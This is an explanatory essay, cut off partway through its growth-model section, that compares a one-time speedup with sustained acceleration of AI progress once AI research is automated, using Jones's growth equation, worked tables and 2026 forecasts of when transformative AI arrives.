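# One-Time Speedup versus Sustained Acceleration in Automated AI Research

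## Levels, rates and accelerations of AI progress

In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and search for better ways to train the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI took over the rest of the work, progress would probably speed up. The pace might rise once, to two or three times what it was, and then hold steady, or it might keep rising because each better system speeds up the search for the next.

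Most writers on the subject have focused on sustained acceleration, in which the pace of AI progress keeps rising. Another question is whether a one-time speedup, the weaker outcome, would be enough to produce AI that transforms the economy.

### Transformative AI as the target

AI that remakes the economy is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could perform, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's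 full-time jobs or over half of its wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, while human-level AI and superintelligence are defined by their abilities. Human-level AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. An AI system could be transformative without meeting either definition if it read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI may therefore be much nearer than superintelligence.

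Nobody can say with much precision how near transformative AI is, partly because of how it is defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several published definitions, says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) restates Karnofsky's definition but adds a condition, absent from the original, that the transition must take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. Leaving this condition out separates when transformative AI arrives from how fast society changes afterwards, and only the arrival date matters for comparing research speedups.

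### What goes into AI progress

Research labour is the work of choosing what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results. Experiment compute is the hardware time that researchers spend on trial runs, and training compute is the hardware time spent building the models themselves. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes both from inference compute, the hardware that runs finished models. The distinction matters once AI systems do research, because more inference compute then supplies more labour by running more copies of the automated researcher. Those copies still need other chips to test their ideas, so a company could have an enormous automated staff and a long queue for experiments.

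*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) arranges the inputs to AI progress in a chain. Human researchers and existing AI systems use experiment compute and inference compute to produce better algorithms. These algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce more capable models, which then help to find the next algorithms. The paper calls this the core feedback loop. Automation strengthens the last link, from capable models back to research.

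A second distinction, which cuts across these inputs, is between software progress and growth in compute. Software progress is any gain that needs no extra hardware, such as better algorithms, data or training methods, or better ways of using a finished model. Chan and colleagues treat the two separately because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better or more plentiful chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A fast feedback loop would therefore operate through software first.

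Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress. Under that assumption, if software progress triples its pace while compute grows as before, total progress runs at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times its old rate. Tom Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* converts software speedups into overall ones in the same way. A claim that research has become "three times faster" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whether it refers to software progress or total progress.

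Trajectories can be compared in years of progress. A year of progress is the amount of progress made in one calendar year at the baseline rate, the pace before the speedup in question. Forethought ties this unit to effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with gains in the efficiency of the software that runs on it, and estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and six years is a millionfold increase. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

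The tenfold figure is rough. With an even split, software would have to contribute a factor of about 3.2 each year, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. That measure leaves out gains in what models can do beyond predicting text, so the true figure may well be somewhat higher. But Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, which makes the unit uncertain too.

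### Four trajectories on a logarithmic scale

When effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase takes up the same height, and a year of progress is one unit on the vertical axis. The height of the curve gives the level of AI, its slope gives the rate of progress, and a bend means the rate has changed.

If the rate stays unchanged, the curve is a straight line that climbs one notch a year.

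In a level jump, progress makes a one-off gain and then continues at the old rate. Discoveries that can happen only once tend to work like this. Tadepalli mentions two: AI developers removed duplicated text from training data gathered from the web, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Both changes gave better models for the same compute, but neither, by itself, made researchers quicker at finding the next improvement.

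A one-time speedup raises the rate of progress from the baseline to a fixed multiple of it, the speedup multiplier *m*, and the rate then stays there. Under sustained acceleration, the rate keeps rising because each advance speeds up the next.

The series below are invented for illustration. They all start from the same point and are measured in years of progress. The one-time speedup uses *m* = 2. In the accelerating case, each calendar year brings 1.5 times as much progress as the year before.

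| Trajectory | Progress in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total after year 1 | Total after year 2 | Total after year 3 | Growth in effective compute over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rate | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Level jump | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10,000-fold |
| One-time speedup | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 million-fold |
| Sustained acceleration | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 9.5 | about 3 billion-fold |

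The last three rows are identical at the end of the first year. If the level jump is spread evenly over those twelve months, even perfect measurements could not distinguish it from a doubled rate until the second year began, and noisy measurements would take longer. A single very fast year is therefore compatible with a lucky find, a lasting speedup or the start of sustained acceleration. The distinction matters because the leads differ in later years. At the end of year three, the level jump is still one year of progress ahead of the unchanged path, while the one-time speedup is three years ahead and gains another year of progress every calendar year.

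A sustained acceleration need not last forever. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats any stretch of accelerating growth as the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears some physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a shortage of some input weakens the feedback loop. A one-time speedup is subject to the same limits and can also run out.

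### Exponential growth is a constant rate

The word "exponential" causes much confusion here because AI progress is already exponential at the baseline rate. Effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, which makes a straight line on the logarithmic plot. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows the same way, gaining more money each year while the interest rate stays constant. Saying that AI is improving exponentially therefore describes the unchanged rate in the first row of the table. A one-time speedup only replaces that exponential with a steeper one.

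Forethought uses small numbers to illustrate the difference between steady exponential growth and accelerating growth. In its example, a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back in as new input, so input grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, 1% growth takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to maintain the growth rate. If output exactly doubles each time input doubles, growth stays at 1%, which is exponential growth with no acceleration. If output instead quadruples each time input doubles, from 20 to 80 to 320, the system adds 8 units to 400, or 2%, and later 32 units to 800, or 4%, so the growth rate itself rises. The two cases differ in how many times output doubles when input doubles, a number that growth theorists call the returns parameter, *r*.

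Human population growth is a real example of a rising growth rate. By Forethought's rough figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140, then 60, then 40. Under exponential growth, all five doublings would have taken the same time.

Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on how progress is measured. Forethought says it is accelerating when each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. This definition is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether two advances are equal in size. Models of automated research often track efficiency instead. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which research labour becomes cheaper and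 more plentiful, but leaves out gains in intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. Cunningham and colleagues have the opposite concern, that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance if capabilities reached a ceiling. They also note that AI systems could improve faster at AI research than at other valuable work, so a year of progress in effective compute may be worth less outside the laboratory than inside it. Their concern is more serious than Ord's for a target like transformative AI, which people will judge by its effects on the economy.

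### Good's intelligence explosion

The focus on sustained acceleration goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord points out that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with each machine designing a successor that is better at design than it is.

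Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because the second machine may well be a better designer than the first and still take longer to produce the third, if the third is much harder to invent. Cunningham and colleagues argue directly against Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

Good's account goes straight from the first ultraintelligent machine to a runaway series, and does not consider a research process that becomes several times faster and stays that way. Much of the later theory also concerns runaway growth. Computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and later Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil described the feedback loop with differential equations, and economists have since adapted their own growth models to it. Interest in such models centers on whether growth rates keep rising, so a permanent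 doubling of the pace receives little attention. Tadepalli's formal definition of an explosion, for example, excludes both a temporary rise in the growth rate and a growth rate that settles at a constant. Ord counts a process that multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount as recursive self-improvement, the general term for AI that contributes to better AI, but sets it aside to study the most extreme kinds of growth. These choices are sensible for studying explosions, but they have left the one-time speedup with much less study than its practical importance might deserve.

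The distinction between the two questions is recent. In a March 2025 note, Forethought listed the initial speed-up from automation and any later acceleration as separate unknowns, but discussed only the acceleration. On 27 May 2026, Greenblatt addressed the initial speed-up in a LessWrong post arguing the claim in its title, *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up even without a software-only singularity*.

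"Software-only singularity" is one of several names for a software-driven intelligence explosion, and authors define it differently. Chan and colleagues describe AI compressing years of progress into months or less through software advances alone. Tadepalli requires that progress accelerate while compute and human labour stay fixed, and sets no minimum size. Cunningham and colleagues call that self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Ord shows that self-sustaining acceleration need not lead to that case, because a growth rate can rise for ever while capabilities remain finite at every point in time.

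Greenblatt's definition is the easiest to check against a calendar. It requires that, after AI research is fully automated, progress keeps accelerating because smarter AI systems improve algorithms at an increasing rate. This must last long enough to produce a large amount of progress, for example at least four years' worth in a single year. The accelerating series in the table reaches that threshold in its third year, with 4.5 years of progress, provided that software alone drives it. A research process that ran at a steady four times the baseline would also produce four years of progress every year, but it would count as a one-time speedup because its pace does not rise.

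## The argument that one speedup is enough

A steady pace covers any finite distance eventually, and a faster steady pace covers it sooner. The case for thinking that a one-time speedup could bring transformative AI much closer rests on this simple fact. It has four premises:

1. On the present path, transformative AI is a finite number of years of progress away.
2. Automating AI research multiplies the overall rate of progress by *m*, a number greater than one.
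3. The rate stays at that multiple until AI reaches the target.
4. Once AI has the necessary capabilities, it has transformative effects on the economy and society.

If all four premises are true, transformative AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would, even if the pace of research never rises again. A critic therefore has to reject a premise or show that the time gained is small.

None of the premises involves a feedback loop, so people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion can still accept the argument. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology has.

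### How much time one speedup saves

Let *D* be the number of years of progress between today's AI and transformative AI, and suppose that the speedup comes after *s* calendar years. Until then AI improves at the baseline rate, so it covers *s* years of progress and has *D* − *s* still to go. At *m* times the baseline rate, the remainder takes (*D* − *s*)/*m* calendar years. Without the speedup it would have taken *D* − *s* years. The difference is the time saved:

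time saved = (*D* − *s*) − (*D* − *s*)/*m* = (*D* − *s*)(1 − 1/*m*)

The table applies the formula to a near target and a distant one.

| Years of progress left (*D*) | Calendar years before the speedup (*s*) | Years saved, *m* = 2 | Years saved, *m* = 3 | Years saved, *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
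| 20 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Doubling the overall rate of progress saves half of the time left when the speedup begins, so even an infinite multiplier could save only the other half. With 20 years of progress left at the old rate, an immediate doubling saves ten years, and going from a doubled rate to a fivefold one saves six more. On Forethought's even split between software and compute, software progress has to run at 3 times its old pace to double the overall rate, 5 times to triple it, and 9 times to increase it fivefold.

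Each year of delay before an *m*-fold speedup reduces the time saved by 1 − 1/*m* years, which is six months for a twofold speedup and almost ten months for a fivefold one. An early, modest speedup can therefore save more time than a late, large one. With 10 years of progress left at the baseline rate, a 1.5-fold speedup today saves 3.3 years, while a fivefold speedup after seven years saves only 2.4.

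This matters because AI research is itself hard to automate fully. Suppose AI can replace a company's researchers only once it can also replace most other office workers. Then *s* is nearly as large as *D*, and transformative AI arrives soon after full automation but only slightly earlier than it would have otherwise. Most of the time saved would have to come from partial automation, which starts earlier but speeds up research by less.

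The speedup does not need to be permanent, either. It has to last for (*D* − *s*)/*m* years, which is 18 months if the rate doubles today with three years of progress left.

### Comparison with sustained acceleration

Sustained acceleration eventually overtakes any one-time speedup, but it may well take longer to produce a small amount of progress. Suppose that the first year of progress takes a full calendar year and that each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Three years of progress then take 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 calendar years. In general, *n* years of progress take 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) calendar years, so 20 years of progress take 4.94. At a doubled rate, *n* years of progress take *n*/2 calendar years, so three years of progress take 1.5 and 20 take 10.

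| Years of progress left | Calendar years at a doubled rate | Calendar years with acceleration | Calendar years with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| 8.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.94 | 2.47 |

The doubled rate reaches a near target sooner because it takes full effect on the first day, while acceleration starts at the old pace. In this example, the accelerating process is faster from the fifth year of progress onwards, but it doesn't catch up until about 8.5 years of progress.

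The crossover depends heavily on the size of the one-time speedup and the rate of acceleration. A tripled rate stays ahead for about 14 years of progress, and a fivefold rate for about 25. If each year of progress takes only 10% less time than the last, a doubled rate stays ahead for about 16.5 years of progress.

Acceleration this regular could not go on for long. By the twentieth year of progress, AI would be making a year's worth of advances in about five days, and the formula implies unlimited progress within the first five calendar years. But acceleration could stop much sooner and still produce 20 years of progress faster than a one-time speedup. If the pace levelled off at five times the baseline, that progress would take about 6.6 calendar years, well under the ten needed with a one-time speedup.

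In the last column, the rate doubles at once and then keeps rising. This is perhaps the most useful comparison, because automation could both cause a jump in the pace and start a feedback loop. Adding acceleration to a doubled rate brings the date forward by about three months when the target is three years of progress away, and by seven and a half years when it is 20 years away. Whether a feedback loop follows the first speedup therefore matters much more for distant targets than for near ones.

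### How many years of progress remain

Nobody can measure *D* directly. The best substitute is a forecast of when AI will reach some specified level, but converting that date into years of progress requires care, because forecasters choose different targets and some already include a speedup in their dates.

Some of the shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, corresponds to full automation of AI research. It is reached roughly when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It would probably meet Karnofsky's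 definition of transformative AI.

On 10 November 2026, all of the group's forecasters thought the researcher milestone would probably come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave the broader milestone a 35–65% chance of coming before 2028. They reached these views partly by comparing several methods, only some of which assume that automation will speed up research further.

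| Method | Includes further speedup from automation | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent linear trend in AI's research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the exponential trend in self-reported productivity gains | No | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, matched to the estimated speedup in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 (median) |

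The three trend extrapolations assume no new speedup, and they still reach full automation of AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model includes a new speedup, but its date is only five to seven months earlier than the one extrapolated from the trend in research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Part of that gap arises because the model usually starts from a higher estimate of AI's current research taste. So, at least on this group's figures, further acceleration has only a small effect on when AI research becomes fully automated.

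However, the recent trend may already contain one speedup. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company behind the Claude models. It was written by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration.

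This makes it easy to count the same speedup twice. About 14 months separate the AI Futures forecast from the end of 2027. At 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, those months would bring about 2.2 years of progress at that earlier pace. A reader might see "about a year away" in the forecast and halve it to allow for automation. But METR estimates that the pace has already nearly doubled, so halving the time would add a second doubling.

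Forecasts this short also rest on fragile evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eli Lifland saying his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions. Lifland's forecast moved three years largely because of this report, and it can move back just as quickly.

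Other forecasters differ even when they look at the same evidence. Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting to METR's findings. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. That estimate allows for slower progress, because its author expected the rapid pace of the time to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

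In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her date doesn't help estimate *D*, because it depends on sustained acceleration, which the argument for a single speedup is meant not to require.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the remaining distance is longer than these trends suggest, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messy. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete in OpenAI's own research with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

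He uses little data from Anthropic, so this does not refute METR's findings about that company, but it is still a serious problem for estimates of *D*. Transformative AI has to do useful work in the economy, and performance on messy tasks probably predicts that better than benchmark scores do.

A *D* of about 3 is in line with the views of many of the people who follow AI most closely, while a *D* of 20 is much more sceptical. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which takes rapid change very seriously, acknowledges in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that financial markets do not seem to be pricing in faster economic growth and that economists remain sceptical of it. Investors and economists may doubt it because they think transformative AI is far off, or because they think even very capable AI would change the economy slowly.

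### Whether the present rate is already enough

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI may need no speedup at all. In his September 2026 introduction to Naam's essay on the intelligence explosion, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

That November, Smith developed the argument further. He observed that in about three years AI had gone from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician, and that people do not count this as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at the same rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains, including robotics and other physical tasks, within a fairly small number of years. An explosion might therefore be hard to distinguish from the rapid but steady progress already under way.

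Smith sets *m* at 1 and argues that *D* is small enough for this not to matter. If he is right, premise 1 is secure and the argument for a single speedup becomes easier to accept. But a single speedup would still make a large difference to when godlike AI arrives. If it is 14 years of progress away, as a date of 2040 implies, doubling the rate now would bring it forward to about 2033, leaving seven fewer years to prepare.

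Smith also regards the present rate as steady, relying on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, while METR's estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic is already much faster than it was before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Continuing at the "present rate" would then mean sustaining a one-time speedup, so premise 3 would have to hold after all.

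Mathematics is perhaps the most favourable example Smith could have chosen. A computer can check many mathematical answers, which gives AI developers a clear signal to train on. Managing a project or running a laboratory provides no such signal, so AI could improve much more slowly at these tasks. Smith's case is strongest for tasks with answers that are easy to check, including a good deal of AI research, and weaker for the rest of the economy.

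### If a breakthrough is missing

The formula assumes that AI developers will reach transformative AI if they continue far enough along their present path. If transformative AI requires an idea that lies off that path, *D* has no definite value, and doubling the pace of ordinary improvements may not help.

The missing idea might be a way for AI to learn quickly. Current language models gain deep new skills mainly when developers train the next version. An automated researcher might think a hundred times faster than a person, but between versions it could reason only with the skills it already had. If important research requires mastering unfamiliar ideas along the way, such a system could do all the work and still make discoveries no faster than humans do.

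Alternatively, AI might become good at practical problems only by working on them in the real world. It would then have to wait for experiments to finish and for customers and institutions to respond, and more computing power would not shorten the wait.

Both objections have reasonable replies. An AI system that could take present methods to their limits would probably also be good enough at research to find new ones. Companies could deploy many copies at once, each learning from different work, and use simulations to supply some of the experience. And Karnofsky's definition requires AI to be good only at the science behind one sufficiently important technology. Still, these replies show only that present methods might be enough.

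The need for an unpredictable breakthrough does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose that each year of progress brings a 5% chance of finding the missing idea. The chance of having found it reaches one half after about 13.5 calendar years at the baseline rate, and after just under seven at double that rate. Researchers could not predict when the discovery would come, but they would still expect it much sooner with the speedup.

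The argument fails if automation does not make the discovery more likely. If the breakthrough will take eight years however fast other research moves, transformative AI cannot arrive before then, and compressing three years of ordinary progress into 18 months saves no time. The argument therefore depends on whether automated researchers would speed up the search for new methods as well as the improvement of existing ones. A value of *m* estimated from ordinary benchmark progress cannot settle this.

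### From capability to economic change

Premise 4 could fail even if AI reached the necessary capabilities early. So far, AI has become much more capable while productivity growth has been fairly strong but unremarkable, employment has seen little disruption, and most people live much as they did before.

Part of the reason may be that useful work consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) divides a research field into tasks that machines can do and tasks that still require people. In his model, the speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how badly a weakness in one task holds back the others.

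The limits are easiest to see in the strictest version of the model, where every task is essential and doing one task better cannot make up for doing another badly. Suppose AI performs a share *g* of the tasks at one *C*th of the human cost. Compared with a field where people do everything, the same research budget then buys progress at this multiple of the old rate:

1 / (*g*/*C* + 1 − *g*)

If AI does half of the tasks at a tenth of the cost, progress is 1.8 times as fast. If AI does the same half at no cost, progress is only twice as fast. To get a tenfold gain, AI has to take over at least 90% of the tasks. Jones's model also allows for weaker bottlenecks, which make the gains much larger. Even then, once AI is very good at the tasks it already does, further improvement in them achieves little, and taking on new tasks matters more.

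Cancer research is one of Jones's examples. AI could help identify a mutation or predict the shape of a protein very quickly. Researchers must then test any resulting drug in cells, animals and people, and much of that work can go no faster than the biological processes involved.

80,000 Hours also expects AI scientists to be held back by not having bodies, and argues that robotics would then become the world's most profitable activity. It estimates that car factories, which now make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make between 100 million and 1 billion human-sized robots a year. It also cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 leads to economic growth of 30% a year, enough to double output in less than three years. People who expect this slower route, through chips and robots, think the change would build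 up over 5 to 20 years.

Such growth would be transformative even if it never accelerated. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that economic growth was perhaps 0.1% a year after agriculture began, rose to over 1% during the Industrial Revolution, and has been steady for the past hundred years. On those figures, the Industrial Revolution, the event used to define transformative AI, was closer to a one-time rise in the growth rate than to an endless acceleration.

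A research speedup can save just as much time when deployment is slow. Suppose that AI is three years of progress away from the necessary capabilities and that the economy needs another ten years to put them to use. At the baseline rate, the effects arrive in 13 years. If the pace of research doubles today, they arrive in 11.5. The speedup saves 18 months with or without the deployment delay, although 18 months looks small beside a ten-year wait.

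The speedup saves less time if preparation for AI happens alongside research. Power stations, robot factories and new regulations may take a fixed number of years to put in place, however good AI becomes. If the economy will not be ready for 13 years, AI that is ready sooner cannot be put to use until then. For a near target, this may be a more serious objection than any doubt about the size of *m*, because most of the remaining delay lies outside AI research.

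Smith replies that technologies do not usually spread smoothly and gradually. A firm has little reason to adopt a technology until it is useful enough to justify its cost. Once it passes that threshold, it affects productivity in that part of the economy rapidly, and the effect is complete fairly soon. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. On this view, the weak economic effects of AI so far do not show that its later effects will be weak, since many uses may still be just below the threshold.

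AI workers might also spread more quickly than electric power did. 80,000 Hours points out that they could slot into existing jobs, whereas a factory that switched to electric power often had to buy new machines and change its layout. An employer who already assigns work by email and reviews it on a screen could give some of that work to an AI system without rebuilding anything.

However, Smith's evidence concerns local changes, and one industry can change quickly while the economy as a whole changes slowly. If a hospital, a law firm and a building company each need a different level of AI before adoption makes sense, they will reach those thresholds at different times, and their rapid changes could be spread over decades. A one-time speedup in AI research would shorten the gaps, so two industries that would have changed four years apart might change two years apart. It would do much less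 for an industry that is waiting for robots, electricity or legal permission.

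## When a feedback loop gives a step and when it gives acceleration

When AI research is automated, each improvement in AI adds to the labour available for finding the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the extra labour more than makes up for the remaining ideas being harder to find, progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the pace either falls back or settles at a new level, depending mainly on whether companies keep adding chips. An equation from growth economics covers all of these outcomes.

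### The growth equation

Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones, published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology improves. Ord writes it like this:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. For AI research, *A* can stand for the efficiency of software, meaning how much research work an AI system does with each unit of computing power.
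- *L* is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers work only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.
- β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

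growth rate = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

Adding researchers raises the growth rate, while past discoveries lower it. If β is 0.625 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 35%. The research workforce therefore has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady.

When the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate returns to its old value once *A* has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is the returns parameter, *r*. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, *r* is 0.8, so at a steady growth rate, efficiency doubles only 0.8 times for each doubling of researchers.

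Jones's equation belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, which not all economists accept. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that several models of an intelligence explosion use this approach, including those by Davidson and by researchers at Epoch AI. The theory treats a shortage of research talent as the main limit on growth in output per worker, an assumption that almost guarantees dramatic effects from automation. Someone who explains past growth differently could expect the same technology to have a smaller effect.

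### Replacing researchers with AI

After full automation, AI systems supply the research labour. Ord sets the amount of labour equal to the compute devoted to research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

*L* = *C* × *A*

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

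Let *p* be the new exponent, 1 + λ − β. If *p* equals 1 and compute stays constant, *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with *A*. This happens exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when *r* exceeds 1.

This follows from the earlier ratio, *r*. A doubling of efficiency now doubles the research workforce. If *r* is 0.8, the doubled workforce can support only 0.8 of another doubling at the same pace, so the next doubling takes slightly longer. The next doubling comes sooner if *r* is 1.3, because the workforce can then support more than a full doubling at that pace.

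The meaning of *r* varies between papers, so it is worth checking when comparing them. Ord uses it for the exponent *p*, while many other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, the exponent is 0.875 and the ratio is 0.8. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the threshold for acceleration.

### When compute stays constant

Suppose that full automation immediately raises the pace of software progress to five times the baseline, and that the company adds no more chips. Let the baseline be 1 per year in natural-log units, which means that efficiency normally grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, the equation gives:

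pace after *t* years = 5 / (1 + 0.625*t*)

After 1.6 years the pace has halved, from 5 times the old rate to 2.5 times. By then software has made as much progress as it would have made in about 5.5 years at the old rate, or eight doublings of efficiency. The pace keeps falling and returns to the old rate after 6.4 years.

Forethought describes the same process with a rule for doubling times. In this example, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, or about 9% longer. The first doubling takes about 53 days and the eighth about 97.

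A small change in β greatly changes the outcome. Throughout the table, λ is 0.5 and the starting pace is five times the baseline.

| β | *r* | Pace after 1 year | Pace after 1.5 years | Years of software progress made in 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.375 | 1.33 | 13.3 | 80 | 22.2 |

In the last row, the pace doubles within ten months and becomes infinite after 1.6 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. The middle row shows a lasting one-time speedup, but this requires *r* to be exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge case because there is no particular reason for *r* to take that value. So if compute never grows, a speedup will almost certainly either fade or turn into acceleration.

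A fading speedup may still last long enough to be useful. How quickly it fades depends on the difference between β and λ as well as on their ratio. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 0.8, but the pace takes four years to halve instead of 1.6.

Even with the faster-fading speedup, the company would reach a near target much sooner. If software and compute normally contribute equally to AI progress, a target three years of progress away requires six years of software progress once compute stops growing. A speedup that starts at fivefold and fades as in the first row would deliver that in about 1.8 calendar years. But a target 20 years away would require 40 years of software progress, which would take more than two centuries. The company would reach that target sooner by keeping its human researchers and buying more chips.

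### When compute keeps growing

Companies are buying many more chips each year, and a growing supply of chips can keep a weak feedback loop going. To calculate the effect, the model has to include experiments as well as labour. Forethought combines the two in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research input = (research labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

Here α is the labour share. If α is 0.5, quadrupling either labour or experiment compute doubles the research input. The input grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of labour and compute. When progress is steady, software efficiency grows *r* times as fast as the input.

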